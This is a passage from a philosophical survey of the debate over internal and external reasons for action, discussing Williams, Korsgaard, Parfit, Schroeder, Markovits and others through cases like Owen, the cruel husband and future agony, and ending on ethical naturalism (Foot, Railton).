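Suppose Owen comes to believe his family and enlists. Williams says this would vindicate the family only if Owen came to believe them by "considering the matter aright", which Williams takes to mean deliberating correctly. But Owen has no motivation from which the ordinary kinds of deliberation could lead him to join the army. If he had one, he would already have had an internal reason to enlist.

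Korsgaard thinks Williams's argument takes for granted a narrow view of what reason can do. In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), she agrees that reasons must be capable of motivating rational people. But she distinguishes the doubt that reason can motivate anyone from the doubt that it can determine which motives people should have. As Finlay presents her objection, Williams has no grounds for the first doubt unless he already accepts the second. If reason requires people to care about certain things, such as the interests of others, then people who don't care about them are to that extent irrational. Their lack of motivation then doesn't show that they lack a reason, just as a student's failure to follow a proof doesn't show that the proof is flawed.

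Williams later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard on this point. If reason can move every rational agent to care about other people, then every rational agent has a capacity to be moved in that way. Korsgaard counts this capacity as part of the motivational set, so the resulting reasons would be internal. But Williams added that someone who builds morality into the idea of a rational deliberator "cannot get that conclusion for nothing". Owen's family would have an even harder task, because they would have to show that any rational person in Owen's position would care about military tradition.

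The demand for an argument is fair, but Sobel shows that Williams has the same problem. Williams lets sound deliberation correct factual mistakes but not supply missing prudence or morality because, he says, every rational agent has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that Williams gives no argument for this claim, and that it wouldn't help him even if it were true. Even if all rational agents wanted to look at great works of art, it would not follow that they had to look at one to deliberate soundly. Sobel agrees with Williams about which corrections to make, but thinks internalists need a different defence of them.

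McDowell denies that Owen has to deliberate his way to the new motivation. According to Finlay, McDowell thinks people may come to respond to reasons through something more like a conversion. Suppose Owen spends a winter with his cousin's regiment, and by spring he sees something admirable in the soldiers' lives that he had never noticed before. He did not reason his way there from what he used to care about. On McDowell's view, he may still be seeing the matter correctly, and if so, he had the reason before he went.

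One worry is that Owen could also come to admire the army because his cousin bullied him or his grandfather made a stirring speech. The internalist can say that none of these changes is sound deliberation. McDowell needs another way to tell them apart, and he proposes that good deliberators have the motivations of a virtuous person. Whether Owen has learned something therefore depends on whether a virtuous person would care about military honour. As Brunero notes, McDowell's position then depends entirely on the defence of his conception of good deliberation.

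Sobel is less sympathetic. He thinks that if someone accepts that reasons must be able to motivate, but not that they must do so through sound deliberation, they are tying good reasons to bad deliberation. That seems unfair to McDowell, because a conversion, such as acquiring an ear for jazz, need not involve any deliberation.

Williams has a better reply, which Queloz quotes: only internalism plausibly treats a statement about someone's reasons as a distinctive kind of statement about that person. If a virtuous person would enlist, that is a fact about virtue, and it would apply equally to anyone else in Owen's position. McDowell could answer that it is also a fact about Owen, because he is failing to see something. But Owen can reasonably ask why it should matter to him what a different sort of person would care about.

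In *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, Lillehammer (2000) thinks that internalists are not entitled to the notion of a sound deliberative route. He asks whether a route's soundness depends on what the agent wants.

Suppose that whether a way of deliberating is sound depends on what the agent wants. Wanting to deliberate in a certain way is not enough to make it sound, because people can want to follow principles that nobody could follow. Someone might resolve to act only on false beliefs, for example, but to do so he would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. Getting the agent what he wants is not enough either, because a man can get what he wants by making a mistake, as when he adds up his money wrongly, bets more than he meant to and wins. And it is circular to define the sound way of deliberating as the one the agent would want to use after deliberating soundly.

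Now suppose that the soundness of deliberation does not depend on what the agent wants. Then Owen ought to deliberate in some ways and not in others, whatever his desires. Since deliberating is something people do, Lillehammer argues, Owen has a reason to do something regardless of what he wants, and that is an external reason. Lillehammer thinks we can't begin to decide whether external reasons exist until we have an account of what makes deliberation sound.

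An internalist might say that the rules of sound deliberation belong to theoretical reason, which concerns what to believe, and so don't give anyone reasons to act. Lillehammer replies that proportioning one's beliefs to the evidence is also something people do, and that on the internalist view some people may have no reason to do it. He thinks they would then plausibly have no theoretical reason to deliberate one way rather than another.

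A simpler reply is that a standard of correctness is not a reason to meet it. Seven and five make twelve, and anyone who gets eleven has added wrongly, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to add seven and five. Similarly, there can be a correct way for Owen to deliberate even if he has no reason to deliberate. I think this is enough to answer the charge of contradiction.

But internalists who answer this way accept that some standards apply to Owen whatever he wants, so they can't object to Korsgaard's requirements merely because those would too.

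### Two other readings of Williams

Finlay thinks nearly everyone has misread Williams. Philosophers usually take Williams to argue from the claim that reasons must be capable of motivating. Finlay finds four versions of that argument in the literature and considers all of them weak, partly for the reasons that Korsgaard and others give. He also notes that Williams knew about many of these supposed flaws and didn't seem to mind.

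On Finlay's reading, Williams starts from the view that to believe something is a reason for you to act is just to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. If this is right, Owen's family believe that the tradition of soldiering explains why Owen would enlist if he deliberated soundly. He wouldn't enlist even then, so there is nothing to explain and their belief is false. Williams would not need to show that Owen can't acquire new motivations in some other way.

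This fits the passage in which Williams asks what Owen would come to believe, but the disagreement is then about the analysis. By Williams's own account, the family would stand by their claim even if they knew that deliberation would never lead Owen to join the army. Either they are contradicting themselves or, as an externalist will naturally say, they mean something that the analysis leaves out.

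Queloz focuses on what internalism is for. Many philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, read it as a rule about what to count as a reason when deciding what to do. Queloz thinks following this rule would make people strangely preoccupied with themselves. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration doesn't check that she has a suitable desire before treating people equally. Her desire for equality shows in how she thinks, but she doesn't have to think about the desire. Queloz compares it to our eyes, which we need in order to see but which don't appear in what we see.

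He therefore takes internalism to explain why people have the reasons they have. Williams called the point of view from which we can give such explanations "the ethnographic stance", after the ethnographer who learns to think as the people around her do without adopting their values. From this stance, we can understand why family honour is simply a reason for Owen's grandfather and not for Owen. The grandfather need not mention his desires when he explains why he enlisted, and would misdescribe his reasons if he did.

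One worry is that people who accepted this explanation would lose confidence in their own reasons. If the grandfather came to think that honour gives him reasons only because of his own dispositions, he might wonder why he should go on caring about it. Queloz finds an answer in Williams's later work. Some of our motivations serve others that we are surer of, and seeing this can strengthen our confidence in the motivations that serve them. Williams tried to show this for valuing truth for its own sake, which leaves open whether anyone could do the same for military honour.

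Queloz also thinks that internalism gives people a basis for disagreeing respectfully. Owen's family could stop treating him like a child who has misunderstood the rules of a game, and argue with him as someone whose values differ from theirs. That is an attractive way to treat Owen, but it doesn't show that internalism is true, because externalists can also respect people they think are mistaken. Queloz presents his account as a way to fit internalism with Williams's later work, and says that Williams need not have had all of it in mind in the 1970s.

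### Newer arguments for internalism

Since few philosophers find Williams's argument convincing, some internalists have looked for other arguments. Brunero examines several and concludes that none gives sufficient reason to accept internalism. Paakkunainen's, for example, starts from the claim that people's reasons would move them if they deliberated well. Brunero thinks that Nate's party is a counterexample to that claim, and that McDowell could accept the claim anyway.

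Alan Goldman compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. Beliefs aim at truth, so reasons for belief are signs that something is true. Actions, he says, aim at satisfying the desires that prompt them, so reasons for action are signs of how to satisfy those desires. Brunero replies with the example of a time he kicked his garage door after a household repair went wrong, hurting his foot and denting the door. The kick satisfied the desire that prompted it, so on Goldman's account it was a complete success, just as walking away would have been if he had wanted to do that, but he plainly had more reason to walk away.

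Goldman answers that rational agents try to satisfy their deepest desires first. Brunero points out that this changes the aim of action from satisfying the desire that prompts it to satisfying one's desires as far as possible. The concept of belief implies that a false belief is incorrect, but the concept of action doesn't seem to imply that an action is incorrect if another would have satisfied more of the agent's desires. An externalist could just as easily say that actions aim at promoting what is valuable.

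Julia Markovits also compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. She thinks what we have reason to believe depends mostly on what we already believe and on rules for reasoning consistently. The exceptions come from the senses, and she thinks action has no equivalent of sense experience. So what we have reason to do should depend on what we already want.

Brunero doubts that reasons for belief work like this. If a doctor prescribes a drug without checking the patient's chart, which records a severe allergy, nothing she already believes may suggest that the drug will do harm. But she had good reason to believe it would, and she should have known better. If she had checked everything and the allergy was extremely rare, it would seem odd to say that she had a reason to expect it, because we couldn't blame her for missing it. Brunero thinks that this is the main attraction of making reasons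 for belief depend on what people already believe. But it doesn't carry over to desires, since a doctor who knows about the allergy and prescribes the drug because she doesn't care is still to blame.

Kate Manne defends her ideal-adviser test by looking at what people do when they reason with one another. She thinks a reason is something the adviser would be apt to mention. Such an adviser treats the agent as someone entitled to make her own decisions, not as an object to manage. Manne argues that an adviser who keeps pressing considerations that could never move the agent has stopped treating her this way, so those considerations are not reasons for her.

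Manne denies that a claim about reasons can be true when there is no point in making it. Brunero thinks that simply replying that it can be true would beg the question against her, and he offers two other replies. First, he argues that her view gives the wrong result for beliefs. If propaganda has brainwashed someone so thoroughly that no adviser could get through to her, she still has reason to believe what the evidence supports. Second, people also reason about one another. Two friends might list the pros and cons of a third friend, Bernie, going to UCLA. They seem to be listing reasons, including ones that would never move Bernie. Manne needs to explain why only conversations with Bernie, and not conversations about him, show us what reasons are.

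Owen's family could have the same kind of conversation while he is out of the room and list his ancestors' service among the pros. Williams would say that it doesn't belong there unless Owen could come to care about it by deliberating. Korsgaard and McDowell can agree with Williams that a reason must be able to move people and that nobody acts without a motivation. But they reject his premise that a rational change of motivation has to start from motivations the agent already has, and the dispute depends on that premise.

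## Cases that seem to show reasons without desires

Many critics of internalism argue from examples in which someone seems to have an obvious reason to do something, but has no motivation from which sound deliberation could lead them to do it. If the reason is real, internalism is false. Mark Schroeder calls this the objection that desire-based theories give people too few reasons.

The traditional examples are moral, but many internalists accept that some possible people have no reason to be moral. Derek Parfit therefore looked for examples about a person's own pain, where it is harder to deny that the person has a reason.

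### Indifference to Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, even though he knows that it will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

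Most people think this man is mistaken, because the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is. He seems to have a strong reason to choose Wednesday. But if no sound deliberation from his present motivations would lead him to prefer Wednesday, Williams has to say the man has no such reason.

One reply is that sound deliberation would change the man's mind. Sobel explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that Michael Smith thinks the man's desires draw an arbitrary line between Tuesdays and other days, which makes them less coherent than they could be. Parfit answers that calling the line arbitrary assumes that a pain's being milder is a reason to mind it less, but its being on a Tuesday is not. These are claims about what is worth caring about, which a desire-based theory is supposed to leave to the agent's desires. Parfit seems to have a point, since we wouldn't call someone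 incoherent for liking a bath every evening except Tuesday, even if we found the habit odd.

In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Sharon Street argues that an agent can be perfectly coherent and still have very strange values. She thinks such agents seem irrational mainly because we haven't imagined them in enough detail. Richard Chappell describes her treatment of Parfit's man in a blog post, "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009).

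Street points out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, he arranges the operation on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday, almost as if another agent took over his body once a week. We may then object to what the Monday man does to the Tuesday man against his will, but this is different from objecting that his preferences are irrational.

Suppose instead that he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls this character Indy and suggests that an unusual evolutionary history might have given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he still feels pain but is detached from it, like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. If the pain doesn't make Indy suffer, Tuesday is a sensible day for his operation.

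Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as anyone would. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce the whole experience of intense suffering, if necessary by convincing its victim that it is Wednesday. Indy must choose between intense suffering from the machine on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. He no longer looks sensible if he chooses Tuesday, and if he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays.

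This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. Street could still say that someone who coherently chose intense suffering on Tuesday would be so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our reaction to him. But the machine raises another problem for Williams. While the man is in agony, he wants it to stop only because he falsely believes it is Wednesday. Like the gin drinker's desire for what is in the bottle, this desire depends on a false belief, so Williams would have to say it gives the man no reason to switch off the machine.

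### Future agony

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit gives what he calls a "decisive" argument against desire-based theories of reasons. Everyone, he claims, has a reason now to avoid being in agony later. But someone could deliberate perfectly and still have no present desire to avoid it. A desire-based theory would then imply that this person has no reason to avoid it, so Parfit concludes that such theories are false.

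An internalist might answer that the example is impossible, since nobody is in agony without badly wanting it to stop. Parfit accepts that people in agony want it to stop, but thinks they may not have wanted to avoid it beforehand. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described such pain as "foreseen but not fore-felt". Imagining the agony vividly, which Williams allows, would probably make most people want to avoid it, but Sidgwick thought this wouldn't work for everyone.

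Williams can accept that such a person has no reason to avoid the agony for its own sake. *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (Reitsma 2026) sets out a simple desire-based theory on which people have reason to be prudent only because of what they want. They may care about their own long-term welfare, or they may need to look after themselves to get other things. Agony interferes with almost any project, so nearly everyone has a reason of the second sort to avoid it. But if a man's only project is to finish his novel, this view implies that he has reason to avoid agony only because it will interrupt his writing, which leaves out the most obvious thing wrong with agony.

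Sobel thinks a desire-based theory can do better. He accepts that we have reasons now to avoid future agony and argues that these reasons can come from our attitudes. He starts from Parfit's own account of pain. Parfit thinks that the bad thing is being in the state of having a sensation we dislike, not the sensation itself. He also thinks that we have no reason to like or dislike any particular sensation. If so, a person's reason to escape agony depends on an attitude they happen to have, much as desire-based theories claim.

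Parfit replies that likes and dislikes are not desires. We can want to avoid a future pain, but we can't dislike it until we feel it. Desires can also be fulfilled, whereas dislikes can't. Sobel answers that liking could still be a special kind of desire despite these differences. A single glass doesn't fulfill a settled preference for one whisky over another either. He adds that likings are just the sort of attitude a desire-based theory should treat as giving reasons, because people who are tasting something know exactly what it is they like.

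This accounts for reasons to escape present agony. For future agony, Sobel proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, which he admits is still vague. Under this principle, if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to make it easier for themselves to get it. When the man is in agony, he will have a reason to want it to end, so he already has a reason to prevent it.

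The transfer principle applies even to people who don't care about their future, so it may seem to give them reasons that don't depend on desires. But Sobel points out that every desire-based theory contains some claim that holds whether or not the agent cares about it, including the claim that desires give reasons. The transfer principle also gives agents reasons to promote what they will later care about. A requirement to help strangers in distress doesn't, so Sobel can accept the principle without accepting that requirement.

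Thomas Nagel raised a difficulty for views of this kind in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), asking why other people's concerns don't give me reasons now if my own future concerns do. Sobel answers that a person lasts through time, so what I will care about in ten years is part of what I care about over my life, but what my neighbour cares about is not. He grants that creatures that existed only for a moment would have reason to serve only the concerns of that moment.

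The principle might also seem to give too much weight to past desires. A child of five may want to drive a fire engine at the age of fifty, but this seems to give the fifty-year-old no reason to drive one if the wish has gone. Sobel can agree, because his principle says only that people should prepare for the reasons they will have. If reasons come only from desires about what is happening when one has them, the child's wish never gives the adult a reason, so there is nothing to prepare for.

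A harder case is a gentle man who knows that he will one day become vicious and want to torture people. On the transfer principle, he seems to have a reason now to make it easier for his future self to torture them. Sobel accepts that cases like this need more discussion.

Parfit defines desire-based theories as counting only present desires, so he would say that Sobel has abandoned them. Sobel thinks the label matters little, because all our reasons would still come from attitudes we have no reason to have. On his view, the Mara who nursed her father has a reason to stop smoking today, because although she doesn't care now that smoking may leave her fighting for breath, she will hate it if it happens. On Williams's view, she has no such reason unless sound deliberation includes considering what one will later care about. Sobel, following Korsgaard, thinks Williams can't rule this out just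 by saying that reasons must be able to motivate.

### The cruel husband

Williams's own hardest example appears in "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989). A man treats his wife badly, and someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her. He asks what the reason is, is told that she is his wife, and answers that he really doesn't care. Suppose nothing else in his motivational set gives him a motive to be nicer either. He feels no gratitude, doesn't mind what the neighbours think, and wouldn't be any happier if she were.

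The man is making his wife miserable, and her misery seems to count morally against what he is doing, whether he cares or not. Williams has to deny that her misery gives him a reason to stop. But Williams thinks we can still call the man ungrateful, selfish, sexist and brutal, and say that things would be better if he treated her well. He doubts that we would learn anything more about what is wrong with the man by also calling him unreasonable.

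T. M. Scanlon replied in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that Williams can't make these criticisms while denying that the husband has a reason to treat his wife better. To call the husband inconsiderate is to say that he fails to give his wife's feelings the weight they ought to have, and if they ought to have weight with him, they are reasons for him.

An internalist could answer that her feelings are reasons for other people, including the neighbours, who see what is going on and care about her. On this view, when they call him inconsiderate, they mean that he is unmoved by things that would move a decent person. This seems to describe his character accurately, but people usually also mean that he is the one who should be giving weight to her feelings.

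Blame is a harder case for internalism. Williams thinks that blaming people involves the thought that they had a reason to act otherwise. Blame often works even on people who had no other motive to behave better, because they want the respect of those who blame them. But it won't work on a husband who wants nobody's respect, and we may have to treat him merely as someone to protect others from. Many people would find this hard to accept, since someone so cold is just the sort of person they would want to blame.

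### Reasons that any desire would support

Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) offers internalists a way to say that the husband does have a reason. In his main example, Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. According to Schroeder, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote the object of one of that person's desires. An act promotes an outcome if it makes that outcome more likely than doing nothing would.

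That is an easy test to pass, and Schroeder thinks some acts may pass it for every desire. Suppose that someone's only desire is for a new pair of shoes. Even false beliefs about the history of Peru might eventually get in the way of buying them, because false beliefs tend to lead to others. So she has some reason to avoid them. The same would be true if she wanted a sandwich instead, or anything else. Someone with many desires could therefore lose any one of them and still have the reason, because the others would support it.

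If moral reasons worked in the same way, everyone would have them, though they would still depend on desires. The husband would have a reason to be kind to his wife whatever he wanted, and he wouldn't have to think of her happiness as a means to getting his dinner. On Schroeder's theory, the desire is a background condition that explains why something is a reason, not part of the reason itself. Ronnie's reason to go to the party is that there will be dancing, and the husband's reason to be kinder would be that his wife is miserable.

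This shows how a reason could come from desires and still apply to everyone. But it is much less clear how the husband's kindness to his wife would promote every desire he could have. False beliefs can spoil almost any plan, but cruelty can help some plans succeed. Sobel is not convinced that Schroeder can give everyone strong reasons to be moral.

Even if these reasons exist, their strength is a problem. Being kinder would make the husband only very slightly more likely to get what he wants. If a reason's strength depended only on how strong the desire behind it is and how much the act helps to satisfy that desire, his reason to be kind would be extremely weak. Schroeder therefore needs another account of what gives reasons their weight.

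### From one's own ends to other people's

Julia Markovits also thinks that internalism can give everyone moral reasons, but she relies on what it takes to value anything coherently. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, divides the argument of her book *Moral Reason* (2014) into four steps:

1. Whatever people value after deliberating rationally gives them reasons.
2. They need some explanation of why it does.
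3. They can't explain this by saying only that each person's ends give reasons to that person.
4. The best explanation is that their ends matter because they themselves matter. But other people matter in the same way, so other people's ends give them reasons too.

Suppose the husband values his garden and thinks he has reason to look after it. If Markovits is right, he is committed to thinking that he has this reason because he himself matters. He then has no grounds for denying that his wife matters, so he has a reason to care about what she values. Since any rational agent could reach this conclusion by thinking about his own ends, the reason would be internal.

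Sobel accepts much of this argument but thinks the third step fails. Markovits objects that it would be arbitrary for someone to value unrelated things, such as pomegranates and the board game Parcheesi, without any account of why they give him reasons. Sobel replies that unrelated values can still be consistent. They can also be easily unified by the principle that whatever people rationally value gives them reasons. This principle is general, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to serve other people's ends.

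Markovits also holds that an outsider must be able to see why something is a reason for the person who has it. Sobel agrees, but he thinks an outsider can see this without sharing the reason. I can understand why your love of pomegranates gives you a reason to buy one without thinking that it gives me a reason to buy one for you. Markovits suspects we can make sense of such reasons only if we connect them to something of value to everyone. We understand a father's reason to help his own child, for instance, because we think it is good that people help their children. Sobel points out that she doesn't argue for this suspicion, and that she would need to in order to show that anyone who rejects it is incoherent.

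Her last argument appeals to humility. She says a stamp collector is dogmatic if he thinks that only his own view of what is valuable counts. Sobel agrees, but says a more modest collector could think that stamps give him reasons and that other people's hobbies give them reasons too.

The husband could take the modest collector's position, admitting that his wife's ends give her reasons, perhaps even reasons to leave him, but denying that they give him any. This view is chilling, but Markovits has to show that he can't hold it consistently. Sobel claims only that someone could disagree with Markovits about what matters without contradiction, not that she is wrong about it.

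### Turning on radios

In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), Chappell says that Parfit's argument from agony is more ambitious than it needs to be, because it counts against nihilists, who think there are no reasons at all, as well as against desire-based theories. A more modest argument would object to the reasons that desire-based theories imply we have. In Chappell's example, Bob is wondering whether to torture a puppy. If Bob wants to do it and would enjoy it, a desire-based theory seems to imply that he has a reason to do it.

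Warren Quinn had already made an objection of this kind with a non-moral example. In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), he imagines a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. The man has no further purpose in doing this, such as hearing music or the news or avoiding silence. Quinn thinks this disposition gives him no reason at all to turn on a radio, because it doesn't involve seeing anything good about doing so. If desires are only dispositions to act, it is hard to see how they could give anyone reasons.

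The example doesn't refute Williams's "only if" formula, but it is a problem for theories on which having a desire is enough to give someone a reason. The internalist needs some theory of that kind to explain why the Mara with a granddaughter has a reason to stop smoking.

One reply is that Quinn's man doesn't really want the radios to be on. On Schroeder's account, a desire not only moves people to act but also directs their attention, so that facts bearing on what they want strike them as important. A man whose hand simply goes to the dial has no such desire. But his behaviour would seem no less pointless if silent radios also caught his eye and he couldn't stop thinking about them.

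Schroeder's more general reply to cases like this is that there is a reason, but it has almost no weight. His example is eating your car. It seems obvious that there is no reason to do this until someone mentions that a car contains more than enough iron to meet your daily needs. Then it seems less absurd to say that there is a reason, just a ridiculously bad one. Schroeder thinks we say there is "no reason" to do something when there is no reason worth mentioning. If so, our sense that the radio man has no reason could be misleading.

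Parfit took Schroeder's concern with such examples as a sign that he doesn't really believe his own theory. Schroeder replies in *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?* that he only admitted the examples have intuitive force and then tried to explain it away. That seems fair, since anyone who defends a surprising theory has to do the same.

But the reply works only if the weight of a reason does not simply depend on the strength of the desire. Suppose the man wants to turn on radios more than anything else. If stronger desires always gave weightier reasons, he would have more reason to turn on a radio in a shop window than to go to his daughter's wedding across the street. The husband's case raises the opposite problem, since Schroeder wants the husband to have a weighty reason to be kind even though kindness does very little to satisfy any of his desires.

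Schroeder thinks a reason's weight is the weight it would be correct to give it in deliberation. One set of reasons is weightier than another if there are weightier reasons for giving it more weight. The resulting regress ends when there are reasons on one side and none on the other. The reasons that settle how much weight to give must be shared by everyone who deliberates, so the radio man can't make his reason weightier just by wanting more badly to turn on radios.

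These shared reasons must come from desires too, so Schroeder has to show that everyone's desires, however odd, support giving weight to the wife's misery and very little to the radios. Nothing in the structure of his account guarantees this. A theory that tied weight to strength of desire would be simple, but it would give the wrong answer in both cases.

### Whether either side can match ordinary verdicts

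Strength of feeling seems to affect some reasons. If I like chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, I have more reason to order the chocolate, and nobody thinks I have overlooked the merits of vanilla. Externalists such as Scanlon and Parfit say that my reason is the pleasure I would get, not my desire for it. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, argues that neither has given a plausible alternative to the desire-based account. If Parfit is right that pleasure consists in having a sensation that one likes, my liking still explains why I have the reason. So Parfit has to accept that some reasons come from attitudes, which is a large concession to his opponents.

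More recent critics of externalism use an example that doesn't depend on what pleasure is. Carla has a thousand dollars to give to either the opera or the theatre. She knows the two are equally valuable, but she cares more about opera, so she seems to have more reason to give the money to the opera.

An externalist could say that Carla would get more satisfaction from giving to the opera. But suppose she has taken a pill that will make her forget the gift as soon as she makes it. Giving to the opera still seems the better choice for her. Perhaps it fits better with her life, given the evenings she has spent at the opera and the friends she has made there. But if she had stopped caring about opera last year, that history alone wouldn't seem to count for much. So her caring about opera now seems to add weight to her reasons for giving to it.

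Externalists could reply that Carla's reasons are equally strong, so although it would be natural for her to choose the opera, she wouldn't be making a mistake if she gave the money to the theatre. The example is a problem for externalists only if we agree that she has more reason to choose the opera, and this is less obvious than the badness of agony.

On a hybrid view, only some reasons come from an agent's attitudes or choices. Ruth Chang defended such a view in 2013, holding that people create some reasons by committing themselves to something, while other reasons exist without any such commitment. Suppose Jane has to choose between becoming an artist and becoming a banker, and the reasons she already has don't settle the matter. On Chang's view, she can give herself a further reason to become an artist by committing herself to art.

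One objection is that people can commit themselves to things that don't suit them. Salim comes from a family of lawyers and decides that prestige and a good income are his reasons to go into law. But what he really cares about is teaching, as he might discover if he spent a year in a classroom. He seems to have had more reason to teach all along, whatever he decided. A hybrid view can allow for this if it holds that the additional reasons come from what people care about, not from what they choose, and that people can be wrong about what they care about.

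Hybrid views count as externalist because they allow some reasons that hold whatever the agent's motivations. Reitsma notes that a realist, someone who thinks there are irreducible facts about what we ought to do, can accept that other reasons depend on desires. Such a realist can hold that the man in Parfit's example has a reason to avoid agony, that the husband has a reason to be kind, and that Carla has more reason to support the opera. This matches ordinary judgements better than either purer theory.

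A hybrid view, which accepts both internal and external reasons, fits these cases partly because it can add a reason of either kind wherever one seems to be missing. It has to explain what makes both kinds reasons, and how to weigh them against each other when they conflict. Internalists who find external reasons mysterious will also find them just as mysterious if there are fewer of them.

### When the two sides do not share the intuitions

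Examples can show that a theory has consequences its defenders hadn't noticed, even if people disagree about whether those consequences are acceptable. The future agony case forces defenders of desire-based theories to decide whether only present attitudes count, and the radio man case forces them to decide whether every desire gives a reason. Parfit sometimes seems to argue that desires can't give us reasons if we have no reason to have them. But he can't rely on that as a general principle, because on his own account of pain, our likes and dislikes give us reasons even though we have no reason to have them.

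It is much harder to use an example against someone who doesn't share the intuition behind it. If an internalist thinks about the husband and still finds it plausible that he has no reason to be kind, retelling the story with more feeling won't help. Reitsma describes a similar standoff over whether there are irreducible facts about what we ought to do. Nagel finds it "glaringly" correct that there are, while the philosopher Marko Jurjako, who thinks all reasons come from desires, finds the idea too implausible to consider. Each can accuse the other of assuming what he needs to prove.

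Parfit sometimes suggests that his opponents lack the concept he is using. In *Normativity*, he discusses R. M. Hare's story about a young Swiss guest who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is just to express concern about it, and since the young man was obviously concerned about several things, he cheered up. Parfit thinks Hare did not understand another use of "matters", on which suffering matters whether or not anyone is concerned about it.

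If Parfit is right that Hare was thinking about a different claim, Hare's failure to share Parfit's intuitions is not much evidence against them. But Hare can say that he doesn't understand Parfit's claim because there is nothing to understand. An example about agony can't settle this disagreement, since each of them will describe the example in his own terms.

More progress is possible when one side can explain why the other would have its intuition even if the intuition were false. We rarely meet people who care about nothing that would give them a reason to be kind, so we may find it hard to believe that the husband is like that. Wanting him to change may also lead us to say that he has a reason. These explanations somewhat weaken the intuition about him as evidence. The intuition about agony is harder to explain away, and people on both sides share it. Sobel thinks that all reasons come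 from our attitudes. Denying that we always have a reason to avoid future agony would have made his view easier to defend, but he finds the claim too plausible to deny.

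## What is good for an agent according to ethical naturalism

Mara's doctor told her only that stopping smoking would be good for her. Ethical naturalists think this remark states a natural fact, just as "smoke damages the lungs" does. Some think it is a fact about the kind of creature Mara is, while others think it is about what she would want if she knew more.

### Living well as a human being

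In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the human good by asking what human beings characteristically do. A good flute player plays the flute well. Similarly, if human beings as such have a characteristic activity, a good human life should consist in doing it well. Plants also grow and other animals also perceive, so Aristotle identifies the characteristic human activity as living by reason. He concludes that the human good is a whole life of reasoning and acting excellently.

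Many modern readers doubt that people have a function as flute players do. Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot recovered the idea by looking at how we describe living things. In "The Representation of Life" (1995), Thompson considers sentences such as "the domestic cat has four legs", which describe a species' way of life. That sentence stays true when a cat loses a leg. Such sentences can be true even if most members of the species don't fit them. For example, mayflies breed shortly before they die, though most of them die long before breeding. We can judge an individual against these descriptions of its species.

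Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), restricts the standard to features that matter in the life of the species. If the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for blue tits, a bird without one has no defect. An owl that can't see in the dark is defective, because owls hunt at night. Human beings need much more, including the capacity to learn a language and enough imagination to follow stories and laugh at jokes. Foot also says that choosing not to have children needn't be a bad choice, because human good isn't the same as the good of a plant or an animal.

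Whether stopping smoking would be good for Mara depends on what human beings use their lungs for. They need breath to walk, talk, work and carry children upstairs. Smoking damages human lungs, and Mara is human, so it makes her less able to live as human beings do. If a living thing is better off when it can live well as a member of its species, stopping would be good for her.

This reasoning does not depend on what Mara wants. The conclusion is the same whether she hopes to dance at her granddaughter's eighteenth birthday, is indifferent after nursing her father, or has a brain injury that makes it impossible for her ever to care about her health.

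The premise linking benefit to the life of the species is the weak one, because a feature can help a species to live without benefiting the individual that has it. Peter Geach remarked in *The Virtues* (1977) that bees need stings, although a bee may die by using its sting. Foot thinks that a wolf that eats without joining the hunt is defective, but that wolf may be better fed and rested than the others. She is mainly explaining what makes someone a good human being, and a function theory of benefit has to add that being a good specimen is good for the specimen. This addition looks harmless in the case of Mara's lungs, but less so in the case of a soldier whose courage gets him killed.

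### What a fully informed Mara would want

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton starts from what people want, but he thinks their actual wants are a poor guide to their good, because people often want things they would wish they had never sought if they knew more about them. His example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable, has an upset stomach and longs for something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Clear liquids would soon make him feel better, but he doesn't want any.

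Railton asks us to imagine Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and situation, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes in working out means to ends. We then ask what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place. As in Smith's advice model, what the idealized agent wants for himself doesn't matter, though Railton is defining benefit rather than reasons. Knowing what the milk would do and how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear liquids, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie.

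Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie, such as his constitution, his present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, give him an "objective interest" in drinking the liquids. On his account, something is good for a person, in the non-moral sense, if and only if it would satisfy one of that person's objective interests. The liquids are therefore good for Lonnie because of these facts, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Lonnie's interest explains what Lonnie-Plus would want for him. Railton compares this to an ideally informed person who gives a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of radioactive decay in a piece of uranium, where the physical facts explain the person's confidence and not the other way round.

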